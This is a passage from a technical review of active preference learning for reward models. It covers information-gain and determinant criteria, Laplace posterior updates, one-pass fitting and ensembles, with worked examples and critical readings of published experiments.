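where both averages are over the posterior. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, estimate this from samples:

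1. Draw M sets of weights from the posterior.
2. Compute the pair's win probability under each set.
3. Average these probabilities and take the entropy of the average.
4. Subtract the average of the M separate entropies.

If one draw gives a win probability of 90% and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693. Each draw alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the estimated gain is 0.368. If both draws give 50%, the estimated gain is zero.

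This method works with samples from any posterior, and Biyik and colleagues use a Metropolis sampler (a random walk through the weights) instead of a Laplace approximation. Sampling adds noise to the estimated gain. When the gain is small, an estimate from M draws is too low by a fraction of about 1/M on average, and its standard deviation is about √(2/M) of the gain, or 14% for 100 draws.

With a Laplace posterior we can skip the sampling. The entropy of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the logarithm of det H, the determinant of its Hessian. A comparison with feature difference x adds c xxᵀ to H, where c = p(1 − p) at the fitted weights. Since det(H + c xxᵀ) = det H × (1 + c xᵀH⁻¹x), the gain is approximately

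½ ln(1 + cv), with v = xᵀH⁻¹x.

For the name pair, c = 0.207 and v = 0.617, which gives 0.060. The spelling pair has a slightly larger c, at 0.249, but its v is only 0.006. A pair scores high only if its margin is uncertain and its answer is hard to predict.

Statisticians have long used the same quantity to design experiments. Their criterion, D-optimality, is to choose observations that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. The quantity is convenient here because c doesn't depend on which reply wins, so we can score a pair without considering each outcome separately.

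The formula is only approximate, even if the posterior is exactly Gaussian. Numerical integration over the same Gaussian gives gains of 0.056 for the name pair, 0.094 for the warning pair, 0.0008 for the spelling pair and 0.122 for the PRISM pair. The formula overestimates these gains by up to a fifth, but it ranks the pairs correctly. It overestimates because it evaluates c at the mean margin, and the answer would be easier to predict under many other plausible margins.

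A weak prior makes the error much worse. If the warning's weight had a prior variance of 100, the formula would give the warning pair 1.63 nats of information. A single answer can't provide more than one bit, or 0.693 nats, and the correct figure is about 0.56 nats. The formula therefore overestimates the information from pairs whose margins are very uncertain. The sampling estimate doesn't have this problem, because it can't exceed one bit.

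### Large pools of candidates

Scoring one pair is quick, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of replies. In each round of their experiments, Shen and colleagues draw 500 prompts with ten replies each. Comparing only replies to the same prompt gives 45 pairs per prompt, or 22,500 in total. Allowing comparisons across prompts gives 12.5 million pairs (they put it at about 25 million, which counts each pair in both orders). They score only a random sample of 20,000 pairs.

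For last-layer Laplace, scoring all 12.5 million pairs would also be feasible. With 4,096 features, computing xᵀH⁻¹x directly takes about 17 million multiply-adds per pair. It is faster to factorise H as LLᵀ and solve Lu = z once for each reply's feature vector z. The variance of a pair's margin is then the squared distance between the two replies' u vectors, which takes only 4,096 multiply-adds. Scoring the whole pool this way takes about 10¹¹ multiply-adds, far fewer than computing the features of the 5,000 replies.

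Scoring takes much more compute with other posteriors. If the posterior is a set of sampled networks, every reply requires a forward pass through each network. A Laplace approximation over adapters requires the backward passes described earlier.

When the options are numbers, such as a robot's control settings, it is possible to construct a good pair instead of searching for one. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, represent the user as a point in the same space as the items and assume that the user prefers the nearer item. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances from the user to items A and B, the user picks A with probability

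σ((D_B − D_A) / (s √(D_A² + D_B²))),

where s sets the noise level. Answers are unreliable when A and B are nearly identical. They are also unreliable when both are far from the user, unless one is much farther away than the other. Under Bradley-Terry, by contrast, answers depend only on the difference between two rewards.

The Info-Synth method puts the midpoint of the two items at the posterior mean, so that both answers are equally likely. It separates the items along the direction in which the posterior is widest and uses a one-dimensional search to find the best distance between them. It estimates the posterior's mean and covariance from samples, but a Laplace approximation would provide both directly.

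This doesn't work directly for text, because there is no simple way to write a reply with a chosen set of features. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore look for existing pairs close to the ideal one. They use a quick filter to select a fraction of the candidates, then calculate the full information gain only for those. They tested this on individual users from a dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, including one user with 1,874 comparisons. Keeping 60% or 20% of the pairs gave accuracy comparable to scoring every pair, in much less time, though keeping only 20% sometimes took slightly more questions to reach that accuracy.

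Info-Synth was also used to tune three control settings of a simulated robot. The robot tracked the target path better with Info-Synth than with random questions in every experiment, and at least as well as with questions chosen from a pool of candidates. An automatic annotator answered according to the tracking error, with some random mistakes. The results support constructing questions when the options are continuous, but they don't show that people's answers follow the proposed noise model.

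### Why batches need diversity

Choosing comparisons one at a time makes the annotator wait while the model refits, and stops several annotators from working in parallel. Biyik and colleagues note that participants in an earlier robot study raised concerns about the speed. The usual solution is to choose comparisons in batches, but then every comparison in a batch has to be chosen before any of them is answered.

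Taking the pairs with the highest individual scores can fill the batch with near-duplicates. In the example, the PRISM pair has the highest gain, at 0.144 nats. A pair with x = (1, −1), in which one reply has the correct name and the other has the warning, has the same gain. By the determinant formula, a batch of 100 comparisons like the PRISM pair would provide 1.77 nats, while 50 of each kind would provide 2.85. The first batch provides less because it repeatedly measures the sum of the two weights and gives little information about their difference.

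Finding the best batch by brute force isn't practical, because ten comparisons have 1,024 possible combinations of answers and the number of possible batches is far larger. Biyik and colleagues instead use a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members are both informative and different from one another.

The determinant criterion accounts for overlap in a similar way. The gain from a whole batch is

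½ ln(det(H + ∑ cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ) / det H),

where the sum is over the pairs in the batch. A second copy of a pair adds less than the first, because the first has already increased the curvature in that direction.

This gives the value of any batch without considering every combination of answers, but there are still too many batches to try. Shen and colleagues use a linear approximation. They start with the whole pool included, calculate how much reducing each pair's weight would lower the determinant, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. If A is the information matrix of the whole pool, this effect is proportional to c xᵀA⁻¹x, so the method favours feature differences that are rare in the pool. But two identical pairs get identical scores, so the batch can include both and lose some of the diversity that makes the determinant attractive.

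### The determinant criterion on language models

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, including entropy, the largest fitted margin, maximising the determinant without the weights c, and BatchBALD, which uses samples from a Bayesian network to estimate the information gain of a batch. They tested one version of the determinant criterion that considered only the new batch and another that also included the comparisons collected so far, as H does in the formula above.

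The reward model was a small network with three hidden layers that took fixed features from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or LLaMA3 8B as input. Shen and colleagues applied the determinant criterion only to the features entering the last layer, but retrained the whole network after each batch. Prompts came from Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, and existing reward models replaced human annotators. Each test prompt had 500 replies, and the researchers measured how well the new reward model ranked them and how highly the annotating model scored its top choice.

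Both versions of the determinant criterion did better than the other methods, and their results varied less between the five runs. Their advantage held across batch sizes from 125 to 1,000 comparisons, and both versions did better with smaller batches. Since retraining on 10,000 comparisons took only a few minutes, Shen and colleagues recommend small batches with frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons between replies to different prompts helped every method, especially entropy.

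These results are good evidence for a last-layer method because they cover three language models and two datasets. The published version, *Active Reward Modeling*, describes the advantage in the same terms. But the experiments do not test the Laplace posterior's covariance directly, since the version that ignored earlier comparisons also did well. They suggest that a varied batch with moderate margins matters more than an accurate account of the information from earlier comparisons. Shen and colleagues also warn that the approach depends on informative features, and human annotators could be less consistent than the models used in their place.

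### Settling the winner of every pair

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights alike, including uncertainty that couldn't change which reply wins. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) instead aims to predict the winner of every pair correctly. If the plausible range for a margin lies entirely above zero, the winner is settled and there is no need to measure the margin more precisely.

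Their greedy rule chooses the pair whose range would have to shrink most to exclude zero. For a range of k standard deviations either side of the fitted margin, the score is

k√v − |ŵ·x|.

With k = 2, the warning pair scores 2.00, the PRISM pair 1.66, the name pair 0.69 and the spelling pair 0.07. The warning pair comes first because neither side is favored to win, while the PRISM pair already has a likely winner. Information gain ranks these two pairs in the opposite order. If k is above about 3.2, the PRISM pair comes first here too.

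Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule can save many questions when most pairs are easy. Suppose there are 100 kinds of pair, each depending on its own weight, and the true margin is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. Always choosing the pair with the widest range spreads the questions almost evenly, so the number needed to settle the last pair grows like 100/0.1², or 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The greedy rule stops choosing the easy pairs once their winners are clear, so its total grows like 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

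They also propose a more complex algorithm with a proven limit on the number of labels it needs for a particular set of pairs. The proof only holds if the questions are chosen without looking at their answers, so the algorithm's last step asks every question from the main rounds again. A practical version reuses all the answers instead.

The greedy rule was more accurate than all five alternatives on Anthropic's helpful and harmless preferences, averaged over 50 runs. The alternatives included random choice, the smallest fitted margin, the widest range and the determinant criterion. Every method trained only a linear layer on fixed Gemma 2 features and chose 50 pairs at a time. The determinant criterion did well early but then improved more slowly. Zhao and Jun say this is because it ignores the answers, but their formula for it uses the current margins, which are fitted to those answers,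 so this may not be the full explanation.

A second test used the reward models to choose among eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen replies, and both gave the greedy rule higher scores on average than every alternative. The advantage over the determinant criterion was smaller, and some confidence intervals included zero.

The test of the more complex algorithm used 100 artificial pairs, 40 of which had small margins that depended mostly on one shared direction. Choosing the pair with the smallest fitted margin did much worse than every other method, because it kept selecting pairs that depended on that direction and left the other directions uncertain. But success was measured by the share of pairs whose range excluded zero, which is close to what the algorithm optimises.

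Determining which reply wins is the right aim if the reward model only has to rank replies. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of reward differences, but this rule stops measuring a difference once its sign is clear. The theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie. If some pairs are tied, the greedy rule would eventually keep selecting them, even though they have no winner.

### Looking for the best reply

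Entropy, information gain and the determinant criterion are designed to learn the reward across the whole pool, and Zhao and Jun's rule is designed to predict the winner of every comparison. Some tasks only require finding the best option. For example, a robot that needs one good golf shot doesn't need to rank the bad ones.

Thompson sampling suits this aim. For pairs, a simple version draws one set of weights from the posterior and finds the best reply under it, then draws a second set and does the same. The annotator compares the two replies. If both draws give the same reply, the algorithm draws again.

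Suppose four replies cover every combination of correct or wrong name and warning or no warning. The weight on the correct name is positive in 87% of draws, and the weight on the warning in 50%. Each reply with the correct name is therefore best in about 43% of draws, and each reply with the wrong name in about 7%. About 61% of the resulting comparisons are between the two replies with the correct name, and these measure only the weight on the warning. Maximizing information gain would instead select a pair that includes a reply with the wrong name, because that pair measures both weights.

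Cercola and colleagues combine these aims in their last-layer Laplace method, which they call Bayesian RLHF. They sample rewards for a set of candidate replies and take the one with the highest sampled reward as the current best. They then choose a rival for it by combining two scores:

J = α × (strength of the rival) + (1 − α) × (variance of the win probability).

The method subtracts each score's mean across the candidates and divides by its standard deviation, which puts both scores on the same scale. At α = 1, it chooses strong rivals, which helps identify the best reply. At α = 0, it chooses the rival whose chance of losing to the current best is most uncertain.

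In the example, suppose the reply with the correct name and a warning is the current best. At α = 0, the rival is the reply with neither, because its win probability against the current best has a variance of 0.051, compared with 0.043 for the reply with only the correct name. At α = 1, the rival is the reply with only the correct name, because it has the higher mean reward of the two.

### Testing the combined rule on a function

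Cercola and colleagues first compared their method with a Gaussian process on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation test with a long, curved valley. Both methods learned from comparisons alone. The neural method used α = 0.5, and each run had a ten-hour limit.

With two inputs, the neural method's final error, averaged over five runs, was 44% lower than the Gaussian process's. The Gaussian process completed only about 850 comparisons in the time allowed. With five inputs, the neural method matched the Gaussian process's final error 200 comparisons sooner, using a fifth of its budget. With ten inputs, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural method completed all 4,000. With 50 inputs, Cercola and colleagues found the Gaussian process infeasible, and the neural method was still improving when time ran out.

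They attribute the difference in speed to the cubic scaling of Gaussian-process computation. But 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 options, whose covariance matrix takes about 14 megabytes, and the machine had 13 gigabytes of memory, so some other part of the implementation must have used the rest. The experiment shows that the neural method can handle many more comparisons than this Gaussian-process code, but a more efficient implementation might have stayed competitive for longer.

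To choose α, Cercola and colleagues ran the two-input problem 38 times with values from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, the method needed the fewest comparisons to reach the optimum, and the number varied least. This supports combining the two scores, at least for a simple function with a single best point.

### Testing it on a language model

The second experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to write the replies and to serve as the basis of the reward model. The prompts came from a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. PairRM, an existing model that compares replies, acted as the annotator. Standard RLHF compared two randomly sampled replies to each prompt, while Bayesian RLHF used its acquisition function to choose the pair.

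The reward model was updated after every 200 comparisons. Training changed about 6 million parameters in its last two layers, but the Laplace approximation covered only the final 512 or so. The posterior therefore left out most of the uncertainty about the trained parameters. The next table gives the share of test comparisons that the final reward model predicted correctly.

| Method | 1,400 comparisons: mean of three runs | Standard deviation | 3,500 comparisons: one run |
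|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (variance only) | 0.596 | 0.001 | 0.587 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.008 | 0.589 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.577 | 0.026 | 0.615 |
| α = 1 (strong rivals only) | 0.593 | 0.001 | 0.635 |
| Standard RLHF | 0.561 | 0.022 | 0.549 |

Bayesian RLHF scored higher than standard RLHF at every α. With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting was ahead by 3.6 percentage points. Most differences between the settings were too small to distinguish with three runs, and α = 0 and α = 0.5 scored almost the same.

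With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting was ahead by 8.6 points. The choice of 1,000 test comparisons can't explain a gap that large, but a single run is little evidence of how much the result would change with different training data. Standard RLHF scored lower than in the smaller experiment despite having 2.5 times as much data, which suggests the variation could be considerable. Both headline results also use the best of five settings, chosen after seeing the test results, which favours the new method.

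The larger experiment did best at α = 1, without the variance term. Cercola and colleagues attribute this to exploration becoming less useful as the reward model becomes more certain. That is plausible, but the result weakens the case for the Laplace approximation, because at α = 1 the posterior affects the comparison only through the sampled rewards that determine the current best reply. The paper doesn't test whether taking the reply with the highest MAP reward would have worked just as well.

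The experiment also doesn't compare the method with an ensemble, although replacing ensembles is one of the method's main motivations. The results support choosing pairs over sampling them at random, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the Laplace posterior and how much comes simply from comparing stronger replies.

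## Updating the posterior after each answer

A new answer changes the MAP estimate, which changes the fitted margins of all the old comparisons. Even with a linear reward, this changes the curvature weight cᵢ of each old term in the Hessian. Computing the exact Hessian at the new estimate therefore means recomputing the whole sum, whereas in ordinary linear regression a new observation only adds one term.

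### How far the old Hessian drifts

Suppose that, after the three comparisons in which only one reply had the correct name, the annotator prefers a reply with a warning to the same reply without one, so x = (0, 1). The estimate of w₂ moves from 0 to 0.401. At the new estimate c is 0.240, so the precision of w₂ (the inverse of its variance) is 1.240. Freezing c at its value before the answer, 0.25, would give a precision of 1.25, which is less than 1% higher. w₁ doesn't change because this comparison doesn't involve it.

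A surprising answer can cause a larger error. The next table includes the three original comparisons and a fourth of the same kind, in which the annotator prefers the wrong name. In the frozen column, all four curvature weights keep the values they had before the fourth answer.

| Prior precision λ | w₁ before | w₁ after | Variance, weights frozen | Variance, weights recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
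| 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.547 | 0.516 |
| 0.1 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 2.51 | 1.12 |

With the weak prior, freezing more than doubles the variance. At w₁ = 2.43, the three wins were nearly certain, so each had a curvature weight of only 0.074. At w₁ = 0.97, each weight is 0.199, so the same three answers constrain w₁ much more tightly.

Freezing the curvature weights can also make the posterior overconfident. Early in a query loop, most fitted margins are near zero, so most weights are near 0.25. If a pair's margin later grows to 3, its weight should fall to 0.045, so a weight frozen at 0.25 is more than five times too large.

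If training also changes the network's features, the feature differences xᵢ go out of date too, and recomputing them takes far longer than rebuilding H (75 minutes in the earlier estimate).

### The rank-one update

If the old curvature weights are held fixed, a new comparison changes H to H + c xxᵀ. The added matrix has rank one because it adds curvature only along x, so the inverse can be updated without another matrix inversion.

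To find the new inverse, we solve (H + c xxᵀ)a = b for an arbitrary vector b. Writing s for x·a and multiplying through by H⁻¹ gives

a = H⁻¹b − c s H⁻¹x.

Taking the dot product of both sides with x gives s = x·H⁻¹b − c s v, where v = xᵀH⁻¹x is the variance of the margin before the answer. So s = x·H⁻¹b / (1 + cv), and substituting this back gives the Sherman-Morrison formula:

(H + c xxᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − c (H⁻¹x)(H⁻¹x)ᵀ / (1 + cv).

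The variance of the compared pair's margin falls from v to v/(1 + cv). For the warning comparison, v = 1 and c = 0.25, so the variance falls to 1/1.25 = 0.8.

With d features, computing H⁻¹x takes d² multiply-adds and subtracting the correction takes about d² more, for a total of about 34 million with 4,096 features. Rebuilding H from N comparisons takes Nd² multiply-adds, and inverting it takes on the order of d³. With 64,000 comparisons, the rebuild takes about 30,000 times as much arithmetic as the update.

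When the features are fixed, this saving matters less than it seems. The processor in the earlier estimates would rebuild and factorise H in about a hundredth of a second. Doing so after every answer, from the first to the 64,000th, would take about six minutes of arithmetic, or perhaps three times that if each refit needs a few Newton steps. Annotators would take far longer to give the answers.

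The update is more useful for planning ahead, because with c frozen the new covariance doesn't depend on the answer. A program building a batch can pick a pair, update the covariance as if the answer had arrived, and then pick the next pair, accounting for its overlap with those already chosen. Once it has H⁻¹x, it can update the margin variance of any other candidate z by subtracting c(zᵀH⁻¹x)²/(1 + cv), which takes about d multiply-adds per candidate.

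### Leaving out the curvature weights

Another way to avoid recomputing the curvature weights is to set them all to 1. This gives the matrix

V = λI + ∑ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which never goes out of date while the features stay fixed. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use it in the practical version of their algorithm because it takes less computation to update. Their theoretical version uses the Hessian itself, recomputed at each new estimate. Both versions choose the comparison whose margin has the largest standard deviation.

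In the running example, V after the three comparisons is diag(4, 1), which gives w₁ a variance of 0.25, compared with the Laplace variance of 0.617. But under both matrices, the PRISM pair has the largest variance, followed by the warning pair, the name pair and the spelling pair.

If every old comparison has the same curvature weight c, then H is c times V with the prior term changed from λ to λ/c. H and this modified V rank candidates identically, and the correct variance is 1/c times the one from the modified V. In the example, λ is 1 and c is 0.207, so the prior term becomes 4.83 and the first entry of V becomes 7.83. Multiplying 1/7.83 by 1/c, which is also 4.83, gives the correct variance of 0.617. If the prior term stays at λ, the ranking is still nearly the same in directions where the data outweigh the prior.

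The ranking can change when some old comparisons were close and others were one-sided. Suppose annotators had given 30 unanimous answers about the name and 12 evenly split answers about the warning, with λ = 1:

| Weight | Fitted value | Variance from H | Variance from V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 2.43 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Warning | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The name is more uncertain than the warning pair under H but less uncertain under V, because V counts each of the 30 predictable answers as fully informative. V still leads to the better question here. The next answer about the name is 92% predictable, so information gain also favours the warning pair, by 0.030 nats to 0.011. Choosing by the width of the margin alone ignores this predictability, and the error in V happens to compensate.

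The variances from V are too small to use as error bars. No curvature weight exceeds 1/4, so where the data dominate the prior, V understates the standard deviation by at least a factor of two. Das and colleagues define κ as the largest value of 1/c over all possible pairs and plausible weights. If V has the prior term κλ, multiplying its standard deviations by √κ makes them at least as large as those from H. With margins of up to 5, κ is about 150, so the scaled intervals are about 12 times wider than the unscaled ones, which is far too cautious for most pairs.

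### Active Preference Optimization in theory and practice

Das and colleagues prove that, for a linear reward on fixed features, the theoretical version's loss on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors. The loss is the best reply's reward minus the chosen reply's. They also construct a case in which choosing prompts at random fails. Each prompt has two replies, and the difference between their features is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). A small random sample probably misses that prompt, and the fitted weights then predict the wrong winner for it. With 1,000 prompts and 50 comparisons, this happens at least 90% of the time. An algorithm that selects prompts with uncertain margins would soon include the unusual one. But the failure of random selection depends on measuring loss on the worst prompt, because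 averaging over all 1,000 prompts would divide the loss by 1,000.

They argue that replacing H with V doesn't affect the guarantee, since the proof already bounds the uncertainty under H by √κ times the uncertainty under V. This shows that the worst-case bound still holds, but not that comparisons chosen using H and V are equally good.

It also follows that V does not depend on the annotators' answers. If the features are fixed, a developer could therefore choose every comparison before the first annotator starts work. The practical algorithm still works in batches and updates V only at the end of each one, so a batch can fill up with near-duplicate comparisons. Updating V after choosing each comparison would reduce this problem without making any annotator wait.

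The first experiment used film reviews from IMDb and a fine-tuned GPT-2. A sentiment classifier replaced the annotator and labelled the more positive text as preferred. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of a pool of 5,000 comparisons predicted preferences more accurately than one trained on a random 40%. After reinforcement learning, the language model trained with an actively chosen 10% beat the one trained with a random 40% in 60% of head-to-head comparisons.

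The second experiment used Gemma 2B and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. The researchers built the training pool so that 4,500 of its 8,000 pairs had reward differences between −1 and 1, and only 1,000 had differences above 3. They expected random selection from this pool to do badly. Active selection gave higher accuracy whether the reward model trained for 5 or 20 epochs, and the final language model again won 60% of comparisons.

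Both experiments used random selection as the only alternative, so their results can't separate the effect of V from the benefit of choosing varied pairs by any method. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the determinant criterion did better with curvature weights than without them, which suggests the weights are worth computing when there is time.

### Moving the estimate without the old data

The rank-one formula updates only the covariance. The estimate must also be updated, and refitting it requires the old comparisons. One can instead treat the current Gaussian posterior as the prior for the next answer and take one Newton step from its mean, much as a Kalman filter does.

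Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) did this for image and text classifiers before the work on reward models, in *Efficient Bayesian Updates for Deep Active Learning via Laplace Approximations*. They keep a Laplace approximation over the last layer, take one Newton-like step when new labels arrive, and update the covariance with the rank-one formula at the new mean. Their printed formula subtracts the correction for every new example from the same starting covariance. This is exact for one example, but the corrections overlap when several examples are similar. With c frozen at 0.25, six copies of the warning comparison would give a variance of −0.2 instead of the correct 0.4. Code should therefore apply the corrections one after another.

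The researchers tested the update on six datasets with between 10 and 150 classes, comparing it with retraining the network on all the data. The update came close to the accuracy of retraining, and it was well over a thousand times faster on CIFAR-10 when they added ten labels to an initial 1,000. It also did better than reweighting 10,000 samples from the posterior. Reweighting gave lower accuracy than not updating at all on the three datasets with the most classes, where they added between 10 and 100 labels.

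The Newton step was too weak to match retraining, so these results needed a step ten times as long. A step 30 times as long sometimes reduced accuracy. The need for such a large multiplier suggests that the Gaussian held the weights too close to their old values, so its covariance may not have been a reliable measure of uncertainty. Huseljic and colleagues also warn that new data move the posterior's peak away from the point where the Laplace approximation was made. They expect this to matter less with up to a few hundred new labels. When they used the update to choose data, they applied it after each label within a batch and retrained the network after the batch.

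### One-pass reward modelling

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, adapt this kind of update to comparisons and prove a guarantee for it. Their method processes each comparison once and then discards it:

1. Compute the new comparison's gradient g and curvature weight c at the current estimate w.
2. Form H̃ = H + ηc xxᵀ, where η is a step size.
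3. Move the estimate to w − ηH̃⁻¹g.
4. If the result is longer than a preset limit B, replace it with the nearest allowed point, measuring distance with H̃.
5. Recompute c at the new estimate and add c xxᵀ to H.

The last step reduces the error from freezing because the curvature weight reflects the new answer. For the warning comparison with η = 1, the estimate moves to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 and the new precision is 1.240, which matches the full recalculation to three decimal places. The method is much less accurate for the dissenting answer under the weak prior. One step takes w₁ from 2.43 to 0.12, well past the correct 0.97, and gives a precision of 0.57 instead of 0.90. The method no longer has the three old comparisons, so it cannot correct their curvature weights.

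Refitting from scratch after t comparisons takes on the order of t log t gradient calculations, because each optimisation step goes through all t comparisons and the required accuracy rises with t. The one-pass method uses a constant amount of time and memory per step. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true weights stay within an ellipsoid around the estimate at every step. H sets the ellipsoid's shape, and its radius grows like √d, up to logarithmic factors. If the algorithm always queries the pair with the widest margin under H⁻¹, the final loss shrinks as fast as in the bound of Das and colleagues, so the method improves on their algorithm in computation.

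The guarantee requires a very strong prior. It assumes η = ½ ln 2 + BL + 1 and λ = 84√2 η(dL² + BL³), where L is the maximum length of a reply's feature vector. With B = L = 1 and 4,096 features, λ is about 1.1 million. A comparison can then add at most 1 to the curvature in any direction, so 30,000 comparisons would change H by less than 3%. At these settings the method is close to gradient descent with tiny steps, and its covariance hardly reflects the data. A developer would have to use a much smaller λ, which the theorem does not cover.

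The experiments also differ from the theory. Li and colleagues consider even the rank-one update too slow for large models, so they use conjugate gradients with Hessian-vector products and approximate the accumulated curvature with a damping term that grows during training. This term is the same in every direction, so it doesn't show which directions the earlier comparisons covered. The exact update would have been practical for a linear head with 4,096 features. It takes 34 million multiply-adds, while running an 8-billion-parameter model on two 500-token replies takes about 8 trillion.

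They choose comparisons by pairing the replies with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, instead of taking the pair with the widest margin under H⁻¹. The next table shows the results on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts with compared replies, with each method limited to 6,400 comparisons.

| Fitting method | Choice of comparisons | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Llama-3-8B: time | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: time |
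|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Random | 69.5% ± 0.5 | 4,876 s | 67.4% ± 0.5 | 4,653 s |
| Maximum likelihood | Active | 69.8% ± 0.4 | 4,982 s | 67.3% ± 0.4 | 4,701 s |
| One-pass | Random | 69.0% ± 0.6 | 1,456 s | 66.8% ± 0.5 | 1,312 s |
| One-pass | Active | 70.4% ± 0.3 | 1,489 s | 67.1% ± 0.5 | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method was more than three times as fast with about the same accuracy. Active choice added 1.4 percentage points to the one-pass method's accuracy on Llama, but in the other three cases it changed accuracy by between −0.1 and 0.3 points. In a separate test on 30,000 randomly selected comparisons, the one-pass method reached a lower loss than maximum likelihood trained by stochastic gradient descent. These results are useful for fitting a reward model quickly, but they provide no evidence about the posterior, because neither the damping term nor the choice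 of comparisons used its covariance.

### When to update, rebuild or retrain

A developer can check whether frozen curvature weights are still accurate enough by recomputing the margins, without rebuilding H. An inequality that Das and colleagues use in their proofs implies that moving a margin by Δ changes its curvature weight by at most a factor of e^|Δ|. If no old margin has moved by more than 0.1 since the software calculated its curvature weight, every weight is within about 11% of its correct value. Every margin variance is then within about 11% too, because H is the sum of an unchanged prior term and terms proportional to these weights. Recomputing 64,000 margins takes about a four-thousandth of the computation needed to rebuild H.

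For a linear head on fixed features, it is sensible to use frozen weights while choosing a batch, then refit the head and rebuild H when the answers arrive. If the annotator answers one comparison at a time, the software can rebuild whenever any margin has moved by more than 0.1. The bound is cautious, since in the earlier example with λ = 1 the variance was only 6% too large after the margin moved by 0.37. Rebuilding also removes the rounding errors that accumulate over thousands of rank-one updates. One-pass fitting makes sense when the device can't store the old feature differences, which took about a gigabyte in the earlier estimate, or when the stream of comparisons is too long to revisit.

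Neither updating nor rebuilding can fix poor features. If two replies have identical features, as "Jacob Zuma" and "Cyril Ramaphosa" did in an earlier example, no answer about that pair changes the estimate or the covariance. Li and colleagues assume fixed features and leave changing ones to future work. If the head still mispredicts new answers after a full refit, the developer should retrain the network, recompute the features of every old reply and build a new Hessian from them.

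## Ensembles, sampling and filtering in place of the Laplace approximation

Ensembles, dropout, Monte Carlo sampling and Kalman filtering can replace the Laplace approximation in the query loop. Each provides a set of plausible reward models, which is all the sampling estimate of information gain requires. The methods differ in how they obtain this set and how much computation they need to update it after a new answer.

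The next table shows how much the results can differ in the two-feature example. It gives the variance of each weight, with λ = 1, after the three comparisons in which only one reply had the correct name.

| Method | Weight on the correct name | Weight on the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.64 | 1 |
| Laplace | 0.62 | 1 |
| Ensemble, different starting points | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble, random priors | 0.40 | 1 |
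| Dropout at 30% | 0.33 | 0 |

### Training several complete models

A full ensemble trains M copies of the reward model on the same comparisons, each with different random starting weights and a different data order. The spread of their predictions is the measure of uncertainty. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and the copies can end up in different ones. An ensemble can therefore represent several quite different fits, unlike a Gaussian around a single minimum.

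With a linear reward and a penalty, the loss has only one minimum, so every copy trained to convergence has the weights (0.880, 0) and the variance across copies is zero for both weights. Randomly resampling the data for each copy, another common way to create variety, doesn't help here because all three comparisons are identical. The spread of an ensemble depends on the randomness that training leaves in the copies, which may have little to do with how tightly the data constrain each weight.

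Random priors are a better source of variety. Each copy draws its own weights a from the prior, and its penalty pulls towards a instead of zero. No comparison moves the weight on the warning, so it stays at its drawn value and has the prior variance of 1. The weight on the name satisfies

w₁ − a₁ = 3(1 − σ(w₁)),

which gives a variance of 0.40. This is too small because it makes no allowance for randomness in the answers. Adding a random perturbation with variance cᵢ to the pull of each comparison fixes this. To first order, the covariance of the copies is then

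H⁻¹(λI + ∑ cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ)H⁻¹ = H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹,

which is the Laplace covariance. For a linear reward, a well-designed ensemble therefore needs M fits to estimate something that a single Hessian provides without sampling error.

Small ensembles have large sampling error. With five copies, a common choice, the estimated variance of a margin is typically off by about 70%. Five copies can differ in at most four independent directions, so with 4,096 features they don't differ at all in thousands of directions.

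Training an ensemble of M copies takes M times as much computation as training one model, and so does retraining after new answers. Scoring a candidate reply takes M forward passes. Five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But the developer never has to compute a Hessian, and the copies can disagree about features as well as about the final weights. An ensemble is most likely to outperform the Laplace approximation when the network is small enough to train repeatedly and still has to learn its features from the comparisons. In the robot-control study described earlier, two copies were enough to outperform it.

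### Many small heads on one network

Sharing most of the network avoids most of this computation. The developer keeps one large network, the backbone, and trains many small heads that turn its features into rewards. The backbone processes each reply once, and the heads add little computation. As with last-layer Laplace, the disadvantage is that differences between the heads' rewards can't reflect uncertainty about features that the backbone has failed to learn.

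In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) added 100 such heads to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each head is the sum of a trained network and a fixed network with random weights, which acts as a random prior. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 replies, and the program selects the pair whose win probability varies most across the heads. For a prompt about whether a comment on water-rich foods was positive or negative, the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

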